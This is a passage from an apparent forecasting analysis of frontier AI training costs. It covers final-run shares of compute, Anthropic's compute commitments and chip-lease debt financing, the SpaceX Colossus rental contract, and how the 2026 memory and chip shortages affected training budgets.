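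MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%. That figure is too low because it removes Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments behind them. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its R&D figure includes rented compute but not hardware it owns. The article gives utilisation during reinforcement learning as 5 to 20% in the text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. Since cost is inversely proportional to utilisation, the choice changes the cost of that phase by a factor of two to five.

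The OpenAI case shows how much depends on this share. The first column below gives rounded estimates for 2024, and the other two are hypothetical.

| | 2024 estimate | Final-run share doubles | Investment doubles, final-run share halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute spending | $7 billion | $7 billion | $14 billion |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Final-run share of R&D | 10% | 20% | 5% |
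| Final runs | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |

The cost of final runs doubles in the second column even though total investment stays the same, and it doesn't change in the third, where investment doubles. A forecaster who looked only at total investment would be wrong by a factor of two in both cases.

Changes of this size are plausible. The gap between 9.6% and 22.6% is a factor of about 2.4, and hyperscaler capital spending takes roughly 19 months to grow that much. A release date can also change the share. With Denain and Wu's one-quarter lag, GPT-4.5, released in late February 2025, counts towards 2024. If OpenAI had released it five weeks later, its cost would have counted towards 2025, and the final-run share for 2024 would have been much smaller.

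In theory, developers at the frontier should spend a smaller share of their compute on final runs than followers do, because they don't know which ideas will work and have to test many of them, while followers can copy what has succeeded. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. If the theory is right, a leader that falls behind might spend more on final runs without raising more money.

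The shares can now be combined to follow one dollar of data-centre investment to a final run:

| Step | Share that continues | Left of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | 64% | 64 cents |
| Five best-supplied developers | 38% | 24 cents |
| R&D, at OpenAI's 2025 share | 50% | 12 cents |
| Final runs, at OpenAI's 2024 share | 10% | 1.2 cents |

Using the higher estimate at each of the last three steps (47%, 75% and 22.6%) gives about five cents instead. Both results treat shares of compute as shares of money and apply OpenAI's habits to all five developers, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. They also cover every final run by all five companies, so the most expensive single run, which the trend baseline tracks, receives only part of the total.

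Applying the same final-run shares to the $6 billion that Anthropic spent on R&D in the first half of 2026 suggests that its final runs in those six months cost between $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion. That range would fit a year in which costs stayed close to Grok 4's $500 million or one in which they doubled, so a forecaster can't determine the cost of a final run from a published compute bill alone.

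### How developers outgrow the industry

Frontier developers' compute spending has been growing much faster than the capital spending that supports it. Epoch AI says hyperscalers' capital spending is growing at a fairly steady 70% a year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

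Anthropic's spending has recently grown even faster. Its third-quarter expense was 4.8 times what it was a year earlier and nearly 80% above the second quarter's. But *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that $5 billion of compute came under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Its spending therefore grew faster than its computing power.

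Growth in dollars and growth in computing power need separate columns, because chips improve:

| Quantity | Growth in dollars per year | Growth in computing power per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capital spending | 1.7× | – |
| AI chips sold each quarter, worldwide | – | 2.5× |
| Total stock of AI chips, worldwide | – | about 3× in 2025 |
| OpenAI's compute | 3× | 4× in 2024 and in 2025 |
| Anthropic's compute | 4× | – |

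The figure for quarterly chip sales comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. It agrees well with growth in capital spending. If spending grows 1.7-fold and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as a year earlier, new computing power should grow about 2.5-fold.

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's compute. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's more than quadrupled. OpenAI's compute rose from about 6% of all AI chips sold at the end of 2024 to about 9% a year later. In principle, a developer can keep growing this way while total investment is flat, if it can outbid other users.

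Some of that growth requires no new data centre. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 site and all of Colossus 1, which was already running and had about 300,000 H100 equivalents. The deal added compute equal to a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but most of the capital spending behind that compute had appeared in earlier years and in another company's accounts.

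The cost of frontier training runs has also been growing faster than hyperscaler capital spending, at about 3.5 times a year on Epoch AI's latest trend. Total investment has grown 1.7 times a year, which accounts for less than half of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest must come from changes in the shares, which capital spending figures don't measure. For now, a developer's own compute spending is the better guide to training costs because its growth rate is much closer to theirs.

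### When there is no more share to take

A developer's share of the world's compute can't exceed 100%, so this source of growth must eventually run out. Epoch AI gives a simple example. Suppose two developers together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and increase theirs fourfold each year, while the world total increases threefold. (These are rates of growth in computing power, although the same numbers happen to describe Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending in dollars.) Their share after t years is:

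> share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

It grows by a third each year, so it doubles to 40% after about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. The starting point is realistic, since Epoch AI puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. The threefold growth of the world total may be too generous. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth of the world's compute capacity at 2.6-fold for the year to mid-2026. Small changes in these assumptions make a large difference to the date:

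| Developers | Starting share | Their growth per year | World growth per year | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 3× | 4.8 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 2.6× | 3.2 |
| All five developers | 38% | 4× | 3× | 2.6 |
| All five developers | 38% | 4× | 2.6× | 1.7 |

The last row, counted from the end of 2025, would put the limit in the second half of 2027. That estimate assumes all five can grow as fast as OpenAI has, which is unlikely.

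The limit would probably constrain developers before any of them came near it. Other companies have reserved much of the remaining compute under long-term cloud contracts, and some, such as Google and Meta, need it for their own very profitable businesses. Supply was already tight in the first months of 2026, and GPU rental prices rose about 30%. Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause, when the two together held perhaps a fifth of the total compute.

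Once developers can no longer increase their share, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to increase its output of computing power at the same rate. With chips improving 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, capital spending would need to grow about threefold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach roughly $3 trillion in 2028 and $7 trillion to $9 trillion in 2029, about a quarter of US GDP or more. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

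If capital spending instead kept growing 70% a year and the shares stayed fixed, the cost of final runs would also grow about 70% a year. Over two years it would rise 2.9-fold, whereas the 3.5× trend implies a 12-fold rise, so a forecaster who extended the trend would overestimate the cost by a factor of four. Investment totals should improve on the trend baseline in this case, because they would determine how fast the largest developers grow. Forecasters would also have this information early, since hyperscalers tell investors roughly how much they plan to spend in the coming year.

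Even then, the R&D and final-run shares could change. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can cut back on experiments to train a larger model. If final runs rose from 10% to 20% of R&D compute over two years, their cost would grow 2.4-fold a year while capital spending grew 1.7-fold a year.

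## What do spending commitments and borrowing terms reveal about future costs?

Spending commitments give forecasters a rough minimum for a developer's compute bill over the coming year. They are a weaker guide to later years because many of the contracts can still change. They also don't separate the cost of training from the cost of serving customers. Borrowing terms depend mostly on who has promised to repay the debt. Forecasters could use them as a sign that money is running short, but they have little direct effect on the price of a training run.

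### From announcement to expense

A single purchase of compute can be reported four times: when a developer announces a plan, when it signs a contract, when lenders pay out the money, and when the cost appears in the accounts. Anthropic's finances include an example of each.

| Stage | Anthropic example | How firmly it binds | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | $50 billion plan for US computing infrastructure, November 2025 | Not at all, until Anthropic signs contracts | Often open-ended |
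| Signed commitment | $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, November 2026 | Varies: some contracts allow cancellation or depend on conditions | Up to 2045 |
| Debt drawn | About $24 billion of a $34.5 billion loan, expected by summer 2027 | The borrower must repay whatever lenders have paid out | Five-year lease |
| Recorded expense | $9.9 billion of compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Already incurred | Three months |

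Spending announcements come earliest but are the least binding, while recorded expenses are certain but come too late to be of much use in forecasting. Press reports of debt usually give the amount that lenders have agreed to provide, which can be far more than they have lent so far. Adding these figures together would count the same chips several times.

### Why $900 billion is not a training budget

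Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they count different contracts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion in seven deals and reports that 70% of it is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Rijo reported that Anthropic gave an overall total of $895.4 billion on November 2. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised the figure to $900.9 billion eight days later.

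Spreading $900.9 billion evenly over the 19 years to 2045 gives about $47 billion a year. The payments that Anthropic expects are much less even:

| Period | Expected payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The simple average is a third too low for the first year and 60% too low for the next three. The fall after 2030 probably means only that Anthropic hasn't yet signed most of its contracts for those years, not that it expects to use less compute.

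Later payments are also less certain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is for arrangements that carry termination rights or depend on conditions, such as the supplier obtaining financing, facilities or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to lease the facility it needs. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due by September 2027, so the first-year figure is much more certain than the total.

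That first year is therefore the most useful part for forecasting. Anthropic's compute expense for the year to September 2026 was about $21 billion to $22 billion, if the last quarter of 2025 fell between the quarters on either side of it. Payments of $70.7 billion would be more than three times as large, which is close to the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI finds in the company's past spending. Payments and accounting expenses don't match exactly, since a company can prepay for a service or spread a cost over several years, but the comparison is still good evidence against a sudden stall in spending.

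The actual bill could well be higher. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so it can meet its obligations if demand is weak. When demand is stronger, it buys more compute at short notice. A forecast based only on Anthropic's multi-year contracts would have missed about half of its compute bill for the third quarter of 2026.

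Applying the shares from the previous section to payments of $70.7 billion implies a total cost of between $3.5 billion and $12 billion for all of Anthropic's final runs that year. The trend baseline, which starts from Grok 4 and assumes costs grow 3.5 times a year, puts the most expensive single run at a little over $4 billion by spring 2027. The commitments are consistent with that forecast, but they would be equally consistent with a run that cost half or twice as much.

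### How firm is the SpaceX contract?

Anthropic's contract to rent the Colossus sites from SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, shows that a headline total can far exceed what the buyer has to pay. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total for the full term in its headline, but either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

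*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the terms soon changed. In June, SpaceX disclosed that neither side could give notice during the first three months, which committed Anthropic to about six months in all. Even at the full monthly rate, six months would cost $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure.

By October, the companies had renegotiated, raising the maximum total to $120.5 billion. The monthly payment will reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Termination notice can begin in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and late May. If Anthropic paid the full rate from October through May, it would pay about $25 billion, a fifth of the new maximum.

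The contract is therefore firm evidence of less than a year of spending, and only a plan after that. At the full rate it would cost $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill at its third-quarter pace, so ending it early would make a large difference. Anthropic has said it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available.

But an end to the contract wouldn't necessarily mean that Anthropic needed less compute, because SpaceX can also give notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers because frontier compute was scarce. It might end the contract to charge another customer more, or to train its own models.

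### How lenders paid for $34.5 billion of chips

Developers also need someone to pay for chips before those chips earn any revenue. Epoch AI describes how investors did this for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPUs:

1. Anthropic committed to lease the TPU systems for five years.
2. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic.
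3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. The debt therefore stays roughly in line with the equipment that lenders could sell after a default.
4. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It then covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

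The debt has three parts, or tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backing | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

Investors trusted Anthropic enough to lend $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing, but these B lenders charged 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, who have that backing. The A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders, and would have accepted a lower rate for that reason alone. The gap reflects both advantages, so Broadcom's backing is worth at most 2.75 points, or about $660 million a year on the full $24 billion.

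The gap also gives a rough idea of how likely lenders think a default is. If the A2 debt is nearly safe, the extra interest on B should be at least the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of their money B lenders would lose. If they expect to lose 60%, a gap of 2.75 points corresponds to a default risk of 4.6% a year, or about one in five over the five-year lease. The lenders' real estimate is probably lower, because they also charge for uncertainty and for holding debt that is hard to sell. The gap measures their confidence that Anthropic will keep paying its rent and that the chips will hold their value, not the size of the next training run.

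Debt matters to a forecast of training costs mainly because lenders can refuse to provide it. Interest rates have only a modest effect on the price of compute. On a five-year lease with equal yearly payments, raising the rate on all the debt from 5.75% to 8.5% would increase the payments by about 8%. Even a rate of 15% would increase them by only 27%, while training costs rise 250% in a year under the trend baseline. Amortised cost estimates leave out interest, so they would not change.

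### Borrowing on harder terms

In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for more of Anthropic's chips. Again, a company will buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic. About $43.5 billion of the financing is senior debt supported by Broadcom, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. That leaves about 31% without Broadcom's support, up from 13% in the $34.5 billion deal.

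Lenders wanted a higher return for taking that risk. *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) reports a return well above the 8.5% on the earlier B tranche, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because a total return can include fees as well as interest.

The deal also came close to failing. Some banks considered leaving because they thought the pay was too low for the risk, according to *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！* (董, 2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reports. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, kept them in by agreeing to higher rates and stronger protection against losses. Many banks were still holding AI loans from earlier deals, which left them less room for new ones. The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds from the $63 billion deal, possibly as early as the first quarter of 2027, and weak demand for those bonds would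 be an early sign of trouble.

Forecasters who track interest rates need to compare similar borrowers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, shows how much the rate depends on who or what stands behind the debt:

| Borrowing | Rate | What lenders rely on |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave loan for equipment that serves Meta | 7% | Meta's contract |
| SpaceX chip lease | 8.28% | SpaceX's credit |
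| CoreWeave's two newest guaranteed loans | 9% and 11% | CoreWeave's own guarantee |
| Turbine and equipment loans to Fermi, a data-centre developer | 12.3–16.9% | The equipment itself |

Even one company, CoreWeave, borrows at several rates. If the average rate on AI debt rises, lenders may have become more cautious, or weaker companies may be borrowing more.

### Is money the limit?

Epoch AI argued in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its main evidence was that investors had lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's expansion, made up of the $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. They arranged much of this before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. Broadcom and its financial partners describe the chip deal as the first of a series meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of capacity through 2028. At the prices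 paid in the two deals so far, the chips alone for that capacity would cost roughly $700 billion to $800 billion.

A sponsored article in The Information, *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, argues the opposite, drawing on a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. The executives themselves were less categorical. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins thought markets would always have money for contracts with creditworthy customers. Lambda's Charles Fisher said the difficulty could be less capital than "choreography", since data centres can take years to build while demand arrives much faster.

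Musk went further in October, writing that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. A day later, in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), Tan cited the $63 billion deal as proof that "there is capital available to finance such growth". Both men had an interest in the matter, because SpaceX competes with smaller cloud companies and Broadcom sells the chips.

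They could both be largely right, because lenders treat strong and weak borrowers very differently. Morgan Stanley roughly doubled the yield on about $300 million of bonds for a data centre that Lambda operates in Kansas City, but still found few buyers. In Indonesia, the banks behind a $3.1 billion loan to ZanKore missed their October target for bringing in other lenders. SpaceX, by contrast, signed final terms in December for a chip lease of up to $51.3 billion.

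Frontier developers are better placed than smaller cloud companies but not fully protected. Anthropic has commitments with Lambda and Nscale, another cloud company that still needs financing, and could lose capacity if lenders turn them down. It also depends on Broadcom, whose backing for the two chip deals could reach about $72 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's warned that Broadcom's risk would increase if it backed several such deals within a short period. The first financial limit on frontier developers may therefore be how much debt their suppliers are willing to guarantee.

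Hyperscalers have funded their spending mostly with their own cash, but the spending is growing faster than the cash coming in. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow (the cash a business generates before investing) was growing about 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon was already close to that point, with $1.2 billion left after capital spending over twelve months, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026).

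Hyperscalers can keep building past that point by borrowing, leasing or selling shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet recently raised $85 billion in equity. But once spending exceeds cash flow, its growth depends on investors as well as profits. If investors provided no more money and the companies had no reserves, capital spending could grow only as fast as cash flow, which would mean a 1.5-fold rise over two years instead of 2.9-fold. Borrowing terms could then give warning of a slowdown that the trend baseline would miss.

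### When suppliers fund their customers

Critics argue that some AI investment is circular, because suppliers give money to customers who use it to buy the suppliers' products. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and in April 2026 committed up to $25 billion more, of which $20 billion depends on milestones. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital. The two new commitments add up to about $125 billion, but if Anthropic spends Amazon's $25 billion on Amazon's cloud, they pay for only about $100 billion of compute. Some of the same money may appear again in Amazon's capital spending when it builds the data centres.

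Guarantees can inflate the totals further. 董 reports that Anthropic expects to pay more than $125.2 billion to lease Broadcom's chips, while Broadcom has promised it $42 billion in financial support and Google has promised $20 billion. Broadcom's $42 billion roughly matches the senior debt in the $63 billion deal, so it is probably a guarantee. If so, Broadcom would pay only if Anthropic defaulted, and a forecaster who counted the guarantee as investment would count the lenders' money twice.

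Circular funding can still pay for real computing power. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon has also offered Anthropic a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. The greater danger is that these financial ties make a downturn worse. If Anthropic struggled to pay, Amazon and Broadcom could lose a large customer and take losses on their investments or guarantees at the same time, leaving them less able to fund other companies.

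The main reply to the critics is that customers are paying. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a compute expense of $9.9 billion. Its revenue over nine months was $33.2 billion, about four times the total Amazon had invested in it by the end of 2025. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay based on usage.

This reply works better for past spending than for future commitments. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. As Kahn points out, many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, and in June they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic's $122 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover the first year's payments even if revenue fell sharply. The payments from late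 2027 average $117 billion a year and depend on future growth.

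## Does a shortage of chips make training more expensive?

A chip shortage can raise or lower the cost of training a frontier model, depending on whether the rise in the price of compute outweighs the fall in the amount a developer can get. In the 2026 shortage, the best-funded developers seem to have paid more and cut back mainly on what they offered customers. Chinese developers, who face a much tighter limit, train smaller models and spend less on them.

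### Where supply runs short

An AI chip needs three main inputs: logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations), high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the advanced packaging that joins them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each input goes to the four leading US chip designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

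| Input | Four designers' share of world supply, 2025 | When supply was tightest |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic dies | About 12% | Not yet a hard limit |
| Advanced packaging | Over 90% | Late 2024 to early 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Over 90% | From 2025, probably through 2027 |

AI chip designers buy a small share of logic dies. Makers of phones and PCs buy most of the rest, so AI chip designers can get more by outbidding them. Hardly anyone outside AI uses HBM or advanced packaging, so a designer who wants more of either has to take it from another AI designer or wait for new factories.

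TSMC relieved the packaging shortage by expanding. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) then became the bottleneck. By May 2026 all three makers had effectively sold out, and some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) still treated HBM as the limit on chip production in October. Logic dies could be the next bottleneck, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips need TSMC's 3-nanometre process and will take up more of TSMC's most advanced capacity.

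Finished chips also need a building and electricity. In April 2026, the head of a cloud company said that "the power that's available through 2026 is already all spoken for", according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). When buildings or power are scarce, new chips can sit unused while rents rise for chips that are already running. Chip prices and rental prices therefore don't have to move together.

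Supply did not shrink during any of these shortages. Packaging capacity nearly doubled during 2025, but demand grew faster. A forecaster who hears of a bottleneck should expect compute to keep growing, but more slowly than developers would like.

Component purchases could in principle give early warning. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. If installation takes another quarter, these steps happen five to seven months before the chip is in use. But Epoch AI published its data for 2024 and 2025 in May 2026, when most of those chips were probably already running.

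### From the price of memory to the price of a chip

Memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

Newer chips carry more memory, so the rising share doesn't show that memory became more expensive. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the older H200. Epoch AI reports that HBM prices spiked in early 2026, but that was after the 63% estimate.

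How far such a spike raises the price of a chip depends on the designer. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. Components therefore made up roughly 27% of the price and memory about 17%. Suppose the price of memory rises by 50%, which raises component costs by 32%:

| What the chip designer does | Chip price | Cost of a training run |
|---|---|---|
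| Absorbs the increase | No change | No change |
| Adds the extra dollars to the price | +8% | +4% |
| Keeps the same percentage margin | +32% | +14% |

The last column assumes that chips make up 44% of the cost of a run, the average that Cottier and colleagues found. It leaves out the memory in the rest of the server, which may also become more expensive.

Nvidia's accounts fit the last row best. It reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) of 73.4% for the quarter to October 2025 and 74.8% a year later. If its component costs had risen by 32% and it had absorbed the increase, its margin would have fallen from 75% to about 67%. If it had raised prices by only the dollar increase in costs, its margin would have fallen to about 70%.

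The comparison isn't conclusive, because Nvidia may have secured memory at older prices and was also moving customers to a new generation of chips. Nvidia may pass more of the increase in memory prices on to buyers later. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the financial year that starts in early 2027.

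### Why a higher price can mean a lower bill

Suppose a developer plans a run and the price of compute then turns out 38% higher than expected. A rise of that size is realistic: Epoch AI put the increase in GPU rents in early 2026 at about 30%, while an index cited by The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* rose 48%. The effect on the bill depends on how much compute the developer still buys:

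> cost relative to plan = price relative to plan × compute relative to plan

The table applies this to the earlier example of a run that needs 400 million GPU-hours at $2 each.

| Case | GPU-hours | Price per hour | Cost | Change from plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 400 million | $2.00 | $800 million | – |
| Developer keeps the compute fixed | 400 million | $2.76 | $1,104 million | +38% |
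| Developer keeps the budget fixed | 290 million | $2.76 | $800 million | 0% |
| Suppliers can deliver 80% of the plan | 320 million | $2.76 | $883 million | +10% |
| Suppliers can deliver 60% of the plan | 240 million | $2.76 | $662 million | −17% |

The developer's total cost rises if it gets more than 72% of the planned compute (the break-even point, 1 ÷ 1.38) and falls if it gets less.

Developers may also choose to buy less when prices rise. Economists describe this with an elasticity, e, which is roughly the percentage by which a buyer cuts its purchases when the price rises by 1%. If e is constant, the cost changes by a factor of 1.38^(1 − e), so it rises 17% if e is 0.5 and falls 15% if e is 1.5. Forecasters would need to know e for frontier training runs, but e is hard to estimate from a handful of runs whose costs are uncertain.

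Old contracts reduce the effect. If a developer gets half its compute at a price it fixed before the shortage, its average price rises by only 19%.

All these changes are relative to the developer's plan, not to the previous year. If the developer planned for its costs to grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, in line with the trend, they would instead grow by a factor of between 2.9 and 4.8 in the four cases. Costs still grow under the tightest limit in the table, but more slowly than planned.

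A 38% increase is also small compared with the trend, which raises costs by that much in about three months. Past cost estimates are so uncertain that a forecaster could hardly detect the effect of such a shortage in them.

### Rationing without a price rise

Suppliers can respond to a shortage by raising prices, making customers wait, or choosing who gets the chips. If the price stays the same, a forecaster who looks only at prices will miss the shortage, and a developer that receives only 80% of the compute it planned to use will spend 20% less than planned.

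Nvidia seems to do some of this. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has always closely monitored how the company divides its chips among cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*.

Queues can last a long time because suppliers are afraid of building too much. Lennart Heim, an AI policy expert who co-founded Epoch AI, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without customers and couldn't keep it 80% busy. Makers of gas turbines, which power some data centres, are similarly wary after a decade of flat demand. Heim expects higher prices to resolve the shortage eventually, but in spring 2026 he thought AI companies preferred to limit each customer's usage rather than charge more.

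Managers ration compute inside companies too. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer, but less than two years later it cut the compute of one of his teams in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026, *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*). Reallocating compute in this way can change the cost of a particular model without affecting Google's capital spending or any market price.

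Who loses out depends on how suppliers ration chips. If they sell to the highest bidder, frontier developers should do well. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, argues that these two companies earn more from each unit of compute than others do and can therefore outbid them. They would then be closer to the case in which compute stays fixed and cost rises by the full 38%. Being able to pay more helps less if suppliers allocate chips on grounds other than price.

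### What developers cut in 2026

The shortage of early 2026 came from a jump in demand. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, attributes it to AI's sudden success in just one use, software development. The Decoder reports that OpenAI went from processing 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion in March. Chipmakers were still selling more computing power every quarter.

Most of the known cuts affected customers:

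- Anthropic made subscribers' usage limits run out faster at busy times. In late March, some heavy users reached a five-hour limit in 20 minutes.
- It also stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions, and lowered a default setting for how its model thinks.
- Its service for developers was available only 98.95% of the time, compared with an industry standard of 99.99%, and some business customers switched to other providers.
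- OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation app, to free compute for coding and business products.

A source told Axios that Anthropic also scheduled training around peak hours. This may delay or lengthen a run, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the compute the run uses.

This evidence is one-sided, because customers notice a usage limit immediately, while outsiders rarely learn when a developer trains a smaller model than it intended. But spending figures also suggest that developers protected research. Downing estimates that less than a third of Anthropic's compute expense went to serving customers in the first half of 2026, when the shortage was severe. Anthropic's large purchases of short-term compute in the third quarter also suggest this, because a company with a fixed budget wouldn't have made them.

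Developers had good reason to protect training because, as Fast Company Middle East points out, those that cut it risk falling behind competitors. Inference also offers more ways to save compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) predicted that everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper models and that developers would work harder on serving models efficiently.

The shortage therefore probably raised the cost of training at Anthropic, or at least didn't lower it. Researchers would need to know how large the training runs were to confirm this.

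By November, chip rents had started to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and in December The Information reported that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reported that even Anthropic was handing chips back. Memory can still be scarce when rents are falling, because it limits how many chips manufacturers can make next, while rents depend on demand for chips already installed. Forecasters who rely on "the chip shortage" therefore need to specify whether they mean a shortage of memory or of chips to rent.

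### Did scarcity hold back performance per dollar?

Scarcity doesn't seem to be the main influence on the cost of computation, because the known component shortages don't match the period before mid-2024 when performance per dollar grew slowly. Packaging was in shortest supply in late 2024 and early 2025, just as growth picked up, and performance per dollar kept rising while memory ran short.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures show what drove growth in each period:

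| Change in quarterly purchases | Q1 2023 to Q2 2024 | Q2 2024 to Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | 7.1× | 2.2× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.06× | 2.4× |
| Total computing power | 7.6× | 5.3× |

In the first period, buyers got more computing power almost entirely by spending more. In the second, better chips contributed slightly more than higher spending.

The timing of new products explains most of the difference. Nvidia's H100 and H200 accounted for 70% of spending in the second quarter of 2024, before any major replacement had arrived. By early 2025, the Blackwell GB200 accounted for almost half of spending, and it delivered about 75% more performance per dollar than the H100.

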